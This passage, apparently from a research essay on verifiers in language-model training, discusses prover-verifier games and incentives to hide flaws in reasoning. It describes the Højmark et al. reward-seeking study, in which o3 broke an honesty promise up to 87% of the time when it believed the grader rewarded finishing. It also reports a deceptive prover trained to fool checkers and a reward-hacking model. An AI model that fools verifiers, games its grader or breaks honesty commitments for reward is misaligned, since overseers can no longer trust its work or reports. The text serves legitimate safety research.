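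Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller verifier would accept. They also trained a deceptive version to write wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and trained the verifier on solutions from both. Human readers with limited time became better at checking the first model's solutions but worse at catching the deceptive one's mistakes. A solution that is easier to check can therefore satisfy someone who only wants a valid proof without being an account of the model's thinking or showing what the model was trying to do.

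A designer can separate the submitted proof from the thinking before it by grading only the proof, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. This puts less pressure on the thinking, but habits may carry over because the same model produces both. Another option is to reward reasoning for its causal effect on the answer. This targets the gap between the written derivation and how the model actually reached the answer more directly than checking whether the reasoning is sound.

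### Whether a critique applies the same pressure

Sending back a critique without a penalty should put less pressure on a model to hide flaws than withholding reward does. Suppose an attempt has a chance *a* of being right, and sending it back would lead to a right answer with chance *b*. If the reward depends only on the last answer, the model's chance of earning it is *a* if the verifier accepts the attempt and *b* if the verifier sends it back. When *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the model does better if the verifier finds the flaw and sends the attempt back, so it has a reason to write down its doubts.

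When *a* is larger than *b*, the policy does better if the verifier accepts the attempt, so it still has some incentive to make its reasoning look convincing. For a lucky guess, *a* is 1. Over many episodes, training would favor whatever wording gets the verifier to accept right answers, even if the policy can't tell which of its answers are right. A discount for late success strengthens this incentive because it lowers the value of another round.

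The pressure returns in full if the reward for the revision depends on the verifier's assessment of the reasoning. This complicates sending back lucky guesses, because the designer can reward the repair only by rewarding reasoning that the verifier rates highly. Even a penalty as small as Guided Verifier's can matter when every attempt in a group succeeds.

All of this is an argument about incentives. Wu and Raghunathan didn't test it in their experiment, because they measured their policy's accuracy, not whether its reasoning became more or less candid.

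### Learning to please the grader

Each loophole so far is specific to one verifier. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model aiming for reward and a model aiming to do the task well behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

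To tell whether a model was seeking reward, researchers changed what it believed about the grader and users. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is seeking reward. To test the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

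They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to be honest. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
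| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. Another result links the tendency to follow the grader to reward hacking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behavior towards the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

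A reward-seeking policy is a problem for every verifier design. It would produce the answer an answer check expects or the kind of derivation a judge prefers, and it would revise its work to satisfy a critic if the critic's approval affected the reward. Better verifiers leave it fewer opportunities to do harm, but they can't train away the tendency to seek reward while pleasing the grader and solving the problem earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues did not compare reward designs, so their results don't show whether checking the reasoning makes a policy more or less likely to develop this tendency.
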